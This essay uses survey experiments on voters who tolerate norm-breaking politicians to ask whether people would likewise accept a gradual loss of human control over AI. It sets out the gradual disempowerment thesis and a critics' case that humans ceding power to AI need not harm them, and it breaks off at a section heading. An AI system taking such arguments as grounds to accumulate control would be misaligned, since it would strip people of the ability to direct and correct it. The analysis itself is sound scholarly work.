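# Where the comparison between voters who tolerate norm-breaking and people who accept losing control over AI breaks down

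## The comparison and how to test it

In surveys across most of the democratic world, large majorities say that living in a democracy is very important to them. Many of the same people vote for politicians who weaken it. People also say that humans should stay in control of artificial intelligence (AI), and by analogy, they may accept losing that control in return for what AI gives them. The analogy works only if whatever makes voters tolerate norm-breaking also influences people who hand things over to AI. The two cases clearly differ, but not every difference counts against the comparison.

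### Voters who value democracy and keep norm-breakers in office

Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions, usually by elected leaders. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), defines the term more broadly, as any "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the institutions that sustain a democracy, which includes military coups. But successful coups against democracies have become rare. Bermeo found that a slower form, "executive aggrandizement", is more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, perhaps by changing how judges are appointed, then passing a defamation law that journalists have reason to fear. Each change goes through a vote or comes from someone who won an election, so the leader can present it as what the people asked for.

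Each act in this process is norm-breaking, meaning conduct by a politician that violates a democratic rule or principle, such as fair elections, a free press or respect for courts. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, counted 197 times that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, downgraded a country between 1973 and 2018. Leaders subverting their own democracies accounted for 88 of these downgrades, and coups for 46. Since the 2000s, leaders of the first kind have caused four in five democratic breakdowns.

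Hungary is a good example because its voters kept a norm-breaking government in power for years and then removed it. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, won four elections and governed for sixteen years. Thomas Carothers describes in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026) how Fidesz used a majority of more than two thirds in parliament to build a patronage system meant to outlast its time in office, and late in its rule set up an agency to intimidate non-governmental organisations. In April 2026, voters threw Orbán out, which Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) called a "stunning rebuke". The new Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, took 71 percent of the seats.

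So the voters' patience had a limit, though they took a long time to reach it. It is less clear that they were punishing norm-breaking itself, because Carothers names corruption as a primary reason for Fidesz's loss of support, and people of all political views dislike corruption. One election also doesn't undo the damage. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), cites research showing that, over the last thirty years, 90 percent of democracies that fell to an autocrat and then recovered went through another autocratic episode within five years.

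It is puzzling that voters wait so long, because most say they value democracy. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik says that most poll respondents in rich democracies rate the importance of living in a democracy at least eight out of ten. Stated support is high in troubled democracies too. Throughout the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was dismantling Venezuela's institutions, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as that democracy is the best system of government.

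Svolik finds two explanations for voters' tolerance of norm-breaking inadequate: that they fail to notice it, and that they care less about democracy than they tell pollsters. Backsliding is harder to spot because it is gradual and mostly legal, but Orbán had already governed for two terms when Freedom House downgraded Hungary to "Partly Free" in 2019, and the opposition and the press had been complaining loudly all along. Svolik has also tested what voters know. Respondents first rate how democratic various practices abroad are, such as prosecuting journalists who accuse a politician of corruption. About fifteen minutes later, they choose between two invented candidates, one of whom proposes the same practice. In Democracy Paradox, Svolik reports that most people understand fairly well what counts as undemocratic, but says the exact share who choose knowingly is still an open question. Indifference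 does not fit the results either. In experiments of this kind in about twenty countries, Svolik has found hardly any group of voters, even a small one, that rewards undemocratic conduct.

Svolik's own answer is that voters make a trade-off. Each candidate offers a package of positions, and a voter who wants strict immigration control may find it only in a package that also includes pressure on the courts. The further apart the parties stand, the more that voter gives up by putting democracy first. Tolerance here means continuing to support something despite a violation or loss one disapproves of, and these voters do disapprove. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how far this tolerance goes in the United States, using invented candidates and a real election in Montana.

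### Losing control over AI without a takeover

Human control over AI means people's practical ability to understand, direct, contest and reverse what AI systems do, both individually and across society. A country whose tax office, courts and newspapers could no longer function without AI programs may have lost control as a whole, even if every clerk still controls single decisions by being able to overrule a program's recommendation.

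Discussions of AI risk have usually pictured a sudden loss of control, with AI systems outmanoeuvring the people who run them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower path, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues first set out in January of that year. They argue that societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages needs people who are fit to work and willing to pay, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content even between elections.

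AI could remove this dependence gradually. If machines do more and more of the work and the thinking, and do it more cheaply, people's usefulness will stop protecting them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Losses in one area then spread to others, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system plotting it. Each handover can make sense to whoever makes it, and those who hold back risk losing out to those who don't. Eventually, the argument goes, people would lose their influence permanently.

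This forecast is built from mechanisms, and its main weakness is that nobody knows how much of the decent treatment citizens get from their governments comes from being needed, and how much from law, habit or conviction. If being needed plays only a small part, losing it would do less harm than the thesis predicts. Still, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) brought the worry to a general audience in October. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are for now too unreliable to take over anything, but that making them reliable poses a slower danger. Driverless taxis first became dependable inside fenced-off suburbs with new roads and predictable sunshine. On this view, making other AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around what AI can do.

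Gradual disempowerment leaves people plenty of time to object. They could vote for limits, demand that humans make certain decisions, or decline to use an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and coordinate well enough to stop the process. The record of voters during democratic backsliding suggests the gloomier possibility that people would notice and let it happen anyway.

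### The inference in four steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the comparison runs like this:

1. Voters value democracy, but they trade some of it away for other gains.
2. People value control over AI, but they gain by ceding some of it.
3. What produces tolerance among voters is also present when people cede control to AI.
4. So people would probably tolerate a loss of control over AI as well.

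Svolik's experiments give solid support to the claim about voters. The claim about AI is plausible at first glance, since people hand tasks to AI systems and benefit from doing so, but using a handy tool is quite different from knowingly giving up control. The argument depends most on the third premise, the shared-cause premise, because without it nothing connects the two claims.

Four differences between the cases could undermine the comparison. First, voters under backsliding fear a rival group's victory and cite that group's conduct to excuse their own side's, but there may be no such rival in the case of AI. Second, backsliding is usually led by an incumbent who uses the powers of office to weaken the checks on that office, whereas control over AI may erode through countless separate decisions. Third, voters can see a good deal of what their leaders do, but people may not notice a loss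 of control over AI. Fourth, people largely gain convenience from AI, by saving time, effort or money, and this may not move them as party loyalty does.

All four objections apply only to the shared-cause premise, not to the finding that voters trade democracy away or the claim that people gain by ceding control. None of them could prove the conclusion false. If the shared-cause premise is wrong, voters' behavior is no longer evidence about AI, but people might still give up control for reasons unrelated to voting.

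### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy compares a case we know something about, the source, with a case we want to know about, the target. The argument is that the target probably shares some further feature of the source because the two are alike in other respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for which of these arguments are good.

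A useful way to lay out the comparison comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who put the source (here, voters) and the target (AI) in two columns, so that likenesses run across the page and causes run down each column. Three terms from John Maynard Keynes fit this scheme. The positive analogy is what the two cases are known to share, the negative analogy is where they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is what is known about the source but not yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. In both cases, people say they value something and are rewarded for giving some of it up, so these features belong to the positive analogy. People who reject the comparison put all four differences in the negative analogy, but some of these differences probably belong in the neutral one for now. For instance, whether AI will split people into hostile camps depends partly on politics that has not happened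 yet.

Counting likenesses and differences to see which list is longer does not work as a test of a comparison, though textbooks have often recommended something close to it. English law shows why. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The company could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents before drinking. A lift is nothing like a bottle of ginger beer, but a later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair work caused a lift to collapse, because the passengers could not inspect it either. The principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. Cranes and lifts are both hoisting machines, so a count of likenesses would have put the crane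 closer to the lift than the ginger beer was. The courts instead considered whether the injured person had been able to inspect the product, because the customer's inability to do so had made the manufacturer responsible in the first case.

Hesse turned this idea into two conditions. The features in the source column must be causally related, and the target must not lack any feature essential to those causal relations. But what counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer. Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of analogy, therefore begins with the inference. He first requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature one wants to carry over, which he calls the prior association. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that the target has no "critical disanalogy": it lacks nothing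 the connection depended on in the source. A disanalogy is any difference between the compared cases, and it weakens the argument only if it concerns what produced the outcome in the source.

How strong an analogy needs to be also depends on how much its conclusion claims. Some analogies are used only to show that an idea deserves serious consideration, which takes much less than showing that it is likely. The inference from voters to AI is meant to show that its conclusion is likely. Even if it fails to show that, the worry could still be reasonable.

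### Three questions for each difference

The first thing to test is whether the difference is real. A difference that seems clear in theory can be less clear in how people argue about AI or use it, and one that holds today may be gone in a few years.

Even a real difference between the two cases undermines the comparison only if the feature that AI lacks helped cause the voters' tolerance. The evidence from politics is unusually helpful here because Svolik's experiments randomly assign which candidates propose something undemocratic, which isolates how much support a violation loses a candidate. The experiments also show that voters punish violations less when the candidates stand far apart on policy or party. But researchers can't randomly assign party loyalty, so when strong partisans turn out to be more forgiving than moderates, some other trait of strong partisans may explain part of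 the gap.

The last question is whether the absence makes people more or less likely to correct the loss. A difference between two cases can make the feared outcome more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a difference that raises the likelihood of an outcome. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does now. Yet ancient Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

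Some of what makes politicians easy to excuse when they erode democracy may also make them possible to remove. Bermeo judged in 2016 that the newer forms of backsliding were easier to reverse than the older ones. Orbán's supporters could stand by him for sixteen years, but because he led the government, other voters could vote against it in April 2026. If people lose control over AI without an incumbent causing it, they may have less to excuse, but they also have nobody to vote out.

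## What voters trade away, and what the AI counterpart would be

Graham and Svolik measured how many supporters a politician loses by breaking democratic rules. They used a candidate-choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented candidates whose party, policies and respect for democratic rules vary at random. Their formula for the choice separates what a voter gains by tolerating a violation from what the voter gives up. With a few changes, the same formula can describe a person who hands a decision to an AI system.

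### What a violation costs a candidate

In August and September 2018, a nationally representative sample of American voters chose between two candidates for a state legislature, sixteen times. Each profile gave the candidate's age, gender, race, profession, years of experience, party, one economic policy, one social policy, and a line about their conduct in politics. Usually this line was unremarkable, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In seven of the pairs, one candidate's line described something undemocratic, such as wanting to prosecute journalists, wanting to redraw electoral districts in their party's favor, or saying that a governor of their own party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Graham and Svolik kept words like "gerrymandering" out of the profiles, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether anything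 was wrong. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic.

The analysis covers 1,691 respondents and 21,604 choices. When both candidates held neutral positions, they split the vote evenly. When one held an undemocratic position, that candidate's share fell from 50.0 to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 13.5). The candidates' other traits were assigned at random, so the undemocratic position must account for the drop. The penalty ranged from 10.2 points for suggesting a ban on protests to 16.1 for wanting to prosecute journalists. Respondents penalized candidates even more heavily for a conviction for underpaying taxes or for several reported extramarital affairs.

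The 11.7-point loss comes from randomly assigned pairs of candidates, some of which rarely occur in a real election, such as two candidates with identical policies or a Republican who stands to the left of the Democrat. Graham and Svolik then looked only at contests between a Democrat and a Republican with different platforms, in which the Republican stood to the right on both policies. In these more realistic contests, the loss was only 3.5 points. If 3.5 percent of voters switch candidates, the gap between the two changes by about seven points. Only 5.1 percent of US House districts in 2016, and 15.2 percent in 2018, were close enough for that to change the winner. By this estimate, the leading party's candidate in every other district could have openly broken a democratic rule and still won.

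Party loyalty accounts for much of this. In contests between the two parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had done anything undemocratic, and 54.8 percent did when their own candidate had. The undemocratic act therefore drove away 13.1 percent of the candidate's supporters within the party, compared with about a third of the supporters who had crossed over from the other party.

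Policy had a similar effect. Graham and Svolik counted respondents as centrists when the two candidates' policies were about equally close to their own, and as extremists when one candidate was much closer. An electorate made up only of centrists would take 12.9 points from a violator, and one made up only of extremists would take 3.0, hence the finding that centrists punish at four times the rate of extremists. The second number is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 11.1, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the ratio.

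People may behave differently with real candidates, so Graham and Svolik also studied an election in Montana. In May 2017, on the eve of a special election for the state's only House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been asking about health care. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so only people who voted on election day could react. In 87 precincts that counted the two kinds of ballot separately, Graham and Svolik compared how each group's Republican vote had changed since November 2016. The assault lowered Gianforte's support among election-day voters by 3.6 points. Voters in moderate precincts punished him, while those in heavily Republican ones were more forgiving, and he won by 50.2 percent to 44.1. Hitting a reporter is an imperfect stand-in for threatening the free press, since some voters may simply have disliked the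 violence, but the pattern is the same as in the experiment.

### The voter's payoff

For a single policy issue, Graham and Svolik's formula is:

payoff from a candidate = −α(x − p)² − δM

The first term is the squared distance between the voter's favorite policy, x, and the candidate's policy, p, multiplied by α (alpha), the weight the voter puts on that issue. With more issues, the formula has one such term for each. M is the violation, which in the simplest case is 1 for a candidate who breaks a democratic rule and 0 for one who doesn't. The weight the voter puts on democracy is δ (delta). The voter chooses the candidate with the higher payoff.

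Suppose that α is 1 and δ is 0.8, that the candidates stand at +1 and −1, and that voters are spread evenly from −1 to +1. If both candidates respect the rules, everyone to the right of 0 votes for the right-hand candidate, who gets half the vote. If the right-hand candidate breaks a rule, a voter at 0.1 gets −0.81 from the violator's policies and −0.8 from the violation, for a total of −1.61. The rival offers −1.21, so this voter switches. A voter at 0.3 gets −1.29 from the violator and −1.69 from the rival, and stays. The two payoffs are equal at 0.2, so the violator loses the voters between 0 and 0.2, a tenth of the electorate, and gets 40 percent of the vote.

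If the platforms move to +0.5 and −0.5 and nothing else changes, the dividing point shifts from 0.2 to 0.4. The violator now loses a fifth of the electorate and gets 30 percent. The voter at 0.3, who stayed before, now leaves. This voter cares about democracy as much as before but finds the rival's policies less objectionable. The table shows the policy payoff that each of three voters would give up by switching. A voter switches if that loss is below 0.8.

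| Voter's position | Price with platforms at +1 and −1 | Price with platforms at +0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Polarization thus makes voters give up more to punish a violator, even if nobody's commitment to democracy weakens. The respondents' choices fit the formula. When the candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out, 15.9 percent deserted the violator, and that share fell as the platforms moved apart.

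Graham and Svolik estimated the weights by fitting the formula to the choices. Democracy got 18.1 percent of the total weight, compared with 32.8 percent for social policy, 27.1 percent for economic policy and 22.0 percent for party. The typical respondent would accept an economic policy about half the scale further from their favorite to avoid a violator. That is a considerable sacrifice, but the typical respondent would not vote for the other party to avoid one.

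The basic formula doesn't account for people judging their own side more gently, as they did in the experiment. Graham and Svolik added a discount for this and estimated it at 48.4 percent, so a violation by one's own party counts about half as much as the same violation by the other. In the example with platforms at +1 and −1, if everyone to the right of 0 belongs to the violator's party, the discount cuts the loss from a tenth of the electorate to about a twentieth.

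### The same trade-off with AI

For AI, the counterpart to the voter's choice is a handover, in which a person lets an AI system take over a task or a decision. As an illustration, suppose that the person accepts when

benefit > δ × perceived loss of control

The benefit is whatever the person gains by handing over control, and δ is now the weight they put on human control. A parent who lets an AI system choose a child's school might save a week of reading but give up some say over the reasons for the choice. To use invented numbers in arbitrary units, if the parent values the week at 0.5, rates the loss of control at 0.4 and has a δ of 0.8, they accept, because 0.5 is more than 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

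Each of the four differences between voters and AI users changes a particular part of this inequality.

A voter who abandons a norm-breaking candidate gets the rival's policies, so part of the reward for staying is keeping the rival out. If AI has no opposing sides, accepting a loss of control brings no such reward. A parent who turns down the AI system would just go back to reading about schools. People would also have no reason to discount the loss of control, as partisans discount violations by their own side. Both differences would make people less tolerant of losing control than voters are of norm-breaking.

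If many separate decisions erode control, the perceived loss shrinks because each decision contributes so little to it. Suppose a thousand people can each make a handover that benefits them by 0.1 but takes 0.001 units of control away from all thousand. With δ at 0.8, a person deciding alone weighs a benefit of 0.1 against a loss of 0.0008 and accepts. If all thousand accept, each gains 0.1 but loses a full unit of control, which they value at 0.8. They would all have been better off if nobody had accepted. A voter in the experiment never faces this problem, because the whole violation appears in one candidate's profile.

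If people don't see how much control they are losing, they weigh the benefit against a smaller loss than the real one. Someone who sees no loss will accept any benefit, however small, no matter how much they care about control.

With AI, the benefit is convenience, and an hour saved may matter less to people than a victory for their party. People may also gradually start using the tool without ever comparing that benefit with anything, in which case the inequality describes their behavior poorly.

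The four differences therefore do not all weaken the worry about AI. Without an opposing side, people would be quicker to refuse to give up control, but they would be quicker to accept losing it if the loss is scattered or hidden.

### Who is opposed from the start

In the worked example, only a tenth of the electorate abandoned the violator, who still lost by 60 percent to 40 because the other half of the voters already preferred the rival's policies. That half would have voted for the rival even if the violator had respected democratic norms. In an even contest, then, a small group of people who put democracy first can decide the result.

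A benefit that everyone enjoys creates no such standing opposition. Suppose everyone benefits from a handover, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 2, and everyone perceives a loss of 1 and has the same δ of 0.8. The people whose benefit is below 0.8 refuse. They make up 40 percent, four times the share who deserted the politician, but the other 60 percent still hand over control. A different spread of benefits would change the split. But an evenly matched politician can lose almost no supporters without losing the election, while an AI service that starts with everyone's support can lose almost half of them and keep a majority.

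People who refuse to use AI also have less power than voters do. A vote for the rival cancels a vote for the violator, but giving up chatbots doesn't offset a neighbor's use of them. People can't always refuse, either. Most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI enters their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*.

AI's benefits are not universal, however. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots. Only 30 percent of all adults said that chatbots help their productivity. Over the next twenty years, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16 percent a positive one. For their own lives, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. Opposition has also grown. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent said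 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, while 9 percent said it does more good than harm. Among adults under 30, 47 percent saw more harm.

Many of AI's opponents have reasons that have little to do with human control, such as the fear of losing jobs, which 79 percent of Gallup's respondents expect AI to reduce. This resembles an election more than the simple model does, since a violator's opponents also object mainly to other things. But people who dislike AI often use it too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a summer 2026 survey in which 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI. These users have to give something up to oppose AI, while half the electorate in the worked example gets nothing it wants from the violator and can vote against that candidate without losing anything.

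### Whether people want control as they want democracy

In Graham and Svolik's formula, every voter dislikes violations, and voters differ only over policy and party. Democracy is thus a valence issue, meaning one on which nearly everyone wants the same thing. Ordinary surveys support this, as more than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy may have problems but is better than any other form of government. If people instead took sides on human control over AI, the comparison would be doubtful even before considering any of the four differences. Some people would welcome what others regard as a loss, so their acceptance would not be tolerance.

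In American polls, human control of AI has almost as much support as democracy. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats gave this answer in similar proportions, although 76 percent of Democrats and only 54 percent of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The Rutgers researchers also found stable demands alongside changing attitudes. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent,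 while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Yet 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 5,023 adults, found that about six in ten Americans would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while 17 percent are comfortable with the control they have. Nearly three quarters of respondents were also willing to let AI help them with everyday tasks at least a little. These answers are compatible, because a person can accept help from a tool and still want to decide when to use it. They therefore don't show hypocrisy or a willingness to trade control for convenience.

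People are much more willing to let AI help than to let it decide. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 adults about eight medical and administrative tasks. For translating for patients, 26 percent would let AI work entirely alone and another 52 percent would accept it if a human did a final review. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5 percent would let AI decide alone, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part. The Rutgers survey covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures, and in each case fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised. Its respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, which is less reliable than a random sample, but its results agree with those of Yam and colleagues, who surveyed a different panel. Axios' *Most Americans don't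 want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60 percent of respondents oppose any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country.

Graham and Svolik's experiment gave people reason to distrust answers like these. Respondents who say they want a human to review insurance claims give up nothing by saying so, just like the 85 percent who praise democracy. Nobody has yet asked these respondents to wait three weeks longer or pay a higher premium for human review. The 5 percent who would let AI decide claims alone should therefore not be compared with the 13.1 percent who deserted their party's candidate, because the second group gave up something they wanted.

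One Gallup question does include a tradeoff. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of Americans want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Only 9 percent prefer the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Slower development would be a real loss to many of these people, since 79 percent of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But the whole country would share that loss, at some point in the future, and any one respondent would hardly feel it. The question also mentioned rules for safety and data security in general, so respondents may have thought of stolen passwords as readily as a loss of human control.

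A closer match to the candidate-choice experiment would have people choose between two insurers. One has a human check every refused claim. The other leaves refusals to an AI system but charges less and answers faster. Researchers could vary the price and waiting time at random to work out how much people will pay to keep a human in charge, which would give an estimate of δ for AI. That estimate would cover only a person's control over single decisions. Someone who insists on human review may get it while society as a whole still loses control.

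### The view that ceding control is no loss

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis accept that humans may lose power but deny that this has to make them worse off. Their favorite example is the aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing, and most other people ended up better off. The critics argue that humans and AI systems with different goals could similarly both gain from trade. Some add that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral consideration, in which case a future where humans hold less power could be good overall.

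The critics argue that humans would still have income from property once machines do nearly everything better. Retired people live comfortably without working because they have savings, investments and government pensions, and humanity as a whole might live off its land, businesses and shares. Humans could get richer even if, as a sceptic may argue, AI systems would probably manage capital better and so end up owning most of it. Suppose that humans and AI systems start with equal wealth, and that human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. After fifty years, humans would own about 9 percent of the total but be more than eleven times as rich as at the start.

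The argument then depends on whether humans could keep what they own. The critics point out that the rest of society could easily rob or kill any one person, and that people are safe mainly because laws protect them. They argue that similar laws could protect humans from much more powerful AI systems. Their opponents ask why such systems would obey, and note that chimpanzees could never have drawn up a law to keep humans out of their forests. The comparison with retired people has a related weakness. Pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too, so workers have good reasons not to take the pensions away. It is not obvious that AI systems would have similar reasons. The hopeful view therefore needs laws to keep protecting humans after humans can no longer enforce or amend them, which is itself a form of lost control.

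If the critics are right, people who hand over control are giving up something that was useful mainly as protection they no longer need, so they are not making the mistake that voters make when they keep a norm-breaker in office. In terms of the inequality, someone who accepts this argument has good reasons for a small δ. The polls suggest that few people share this outlook today, though no pollster asked whether people would still want to be in charge in a world where the law kept humans safe and rich. Some would probably say yes, just as some people value democracy for its own sake and would not exchange it for a kind and competent dictator.

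## Whether AI offers an opposing side to fear or blame

Voters who stay with a norm-breaking politician usually have an opposing side in mind, which can give them three reasons to stay. They may expect its politicians to break the rules as soon as they can. They may excuse their own politician because they think the other side behaves even worse. And the other side is often their only alternative, because in a two-party contest the surest way to punish their own candidate is to elect the opponent. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and some fit the case of AI much better than others.

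### Fear that the other side will break the rules first

In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) surveyed 1,973 Americans to test whether people give up democratic rules because they expect their opponents to do so first. Partisans were willing to subvert democratic norms to the extent that they thought the other party's supporters were. In a post about the study, Braley and colleagues add that Democrats and Republicans overestimated each other's willingness by similar amounts. The link between expecting subversion and accepting it held after the researchers accounted for how strongly people identified with their party and how much they disliked the other one.

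The link could also run the other way, since someone who already wants to bend the rules has a motive to believe their opponents would too. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants. They asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy, and after each answer told them how the other side's supporters had actually answered in surveys. Compared with people who got no feedback, these partisans became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them.

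The finding also holds outside the American two-party system. *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) repeated the experiment in Germany, where voters have several parties to fear. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert norms was 0.19 among people who got the correction and 0.25 among people who didn't, a slightly larger effect than the American one. But about three quarters of the willingness remained, so either the correction removed only some of the fear or people had other reasons as well.

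Braley and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by cheating whatever the other one does. Voters who would keep the rules if they trusted their opponents are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter values a democracy in which both sides keep the rules at 10, and being the only side that keeps them at 0. Breaking the rules is worth 6 if the opponents keep them and 4 if they don't. If p is the probability that the opponents will break the rules, the voter expects

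keeping the rules = 10(1 − p)

breaking them = 6(1 − p) + 4p = 6 − 2p

Keeping the rules is the better choice as long as p is below one half. At p = 0.2, keeping them is worth 8 and breaking them is worth 5.6. At p = 0.6, keeping them is worth 4 and breaking them is worth 4.8. The voter at 0.6 values democracy as much as the voter at 0.2 and differs only in being more pessimistic about the opponents. A politician who keeps accusing the other party of stealing elections can therefore win support for breaking the rules without changing what anybody values.

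### Fearing opponents and disliking them

A voter can fear subversion without feeling hostile to the other party, or the reverse, though many warnings about polarization treat the two as one thing. A Republican might find Democrats insufferable and still trust them to count votes honestly, in which case p is low and there is nothing to pre-empt. Another might get on well with Democratic neighbors and still expect their party to rig the next election.

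If dislike of opponents caused tolerance of norm-breaking, people who came to like their opponents more should become more protective of democracy. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) tested this in five experiments with more than 12,000 Americans. In most of them, participants played three rounds of a game with supporters of the other party, who were given money and sent the participant either a large share of it or nothing. Generous partners made participants feel much warmer toward the other party, but no more supportive of democratic norms and no less loyal to their own party's legislators. The experiments measured only immediate effects and were better at reducing hostility than at raising it, so they can't rule out that decades of growing dislike have done some damage.

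A larger test points the same way. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, 2024) compared 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Of these, 23 reduced hostility toward the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by at most 5.8 points. The most effective of the six was Braley and colleagues' correction. A treatment meant to make the other party seem less threatening at elections was among the least effective, which suggests that expecting opponents to cheat matters more than the prospect of losing to them.

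Dislike may still affect how people vote. In the same study, treatments that reduced hostility also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates, as distinct from undemocratic practices. That makes sense if dislike mostly makes people less willing to vote for the other party. Someone can condemn a ban on protests and still dislike the only candidate who opposes it too much to vote for them. But this is a pattern across treatments, and Broockman and colleagues found no such effect on loyalty to legislators.

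Results from other countries complicate matters. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, in which some participants named at least three things they had in common with their political opponents. Hostility fell by 3 to 10 points out of 100 and support for democratic principles rose, except in the United States, where the exercise had no effect. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may have grown too strong for an experiment to reduce. That can't explain the results of Broockman and colleagues, whose American participants did warm to the other side. The exercise may have lowered p as well as hostility, since someone who lists three things they share with their opponents may well conclude that respect for elections is one of them.

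For the comparison with AI to hold, people would therefore have to expect a rival to abandon the rules first, not merely dislike that rival.

### Whether excuses make people tolerant

Politicians who weaken democracy often say that they are protecting it from the other side. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) measured how much this helps them, using two experiments with a total of 5,008 participants. In the first, 3,008 Americans read a news story in the days before the 2024 presidential election about a state legislature that had passed a law letting an official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections on evidence of wrongdoing. The story randomly named either Democrats or Republicans as the law's sponsors. Depending on the version, the sponsors' spokesperson declined to comment, appealed to the party's mandate from voters, or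 claimed that the law would stop the other party from committing election fraud. In every version, opponents and a non-partisan organisation criticised the law.

People supported the law more when their own party had passed it, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accusing the other party of fraud raised support by only 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Inattention explains some of this, because only 59 percent could correctly say afterwards what reason the spokesperson had given. Among those who could recall the details, the accusation raised support by about 0.06 and party raised it by 0.27, though a comparison limited to this group is less reliable than the full experiment.

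In Poland, Bor and Mazepus had 2,000 participants read a story about a government taking control of public television. To make them pay closer attention, anyone who got the details wrong had to read it again. Blaming the opposing party now raised support by 0.04 overall and by 0.08 among people whose favorite party was taking control. The effect of party itself was 0.20. This effect is probably larger in Poland partly because the experiment compared people's most and least liked parties out of sixteen.

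An excuse therefore seems to have little effect when a politician supplies it. People may supply their own. An American reading about an election law in November 2024 had already heard months of accusations against the other party and didn't need a spokesperson to repeat them. But the experiments give no reason to think that voters withheld their support until somebody gave them an excuse. They favored their own party's law even when the party's spokesperson said nothing and everyone else quoted in the story attacked it.

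So if AI offers nobody to blame, the comparison loses little, because blaming opponents probably produced only a small part of the voters' tolerance.

### Voters who cool toward their party and stay

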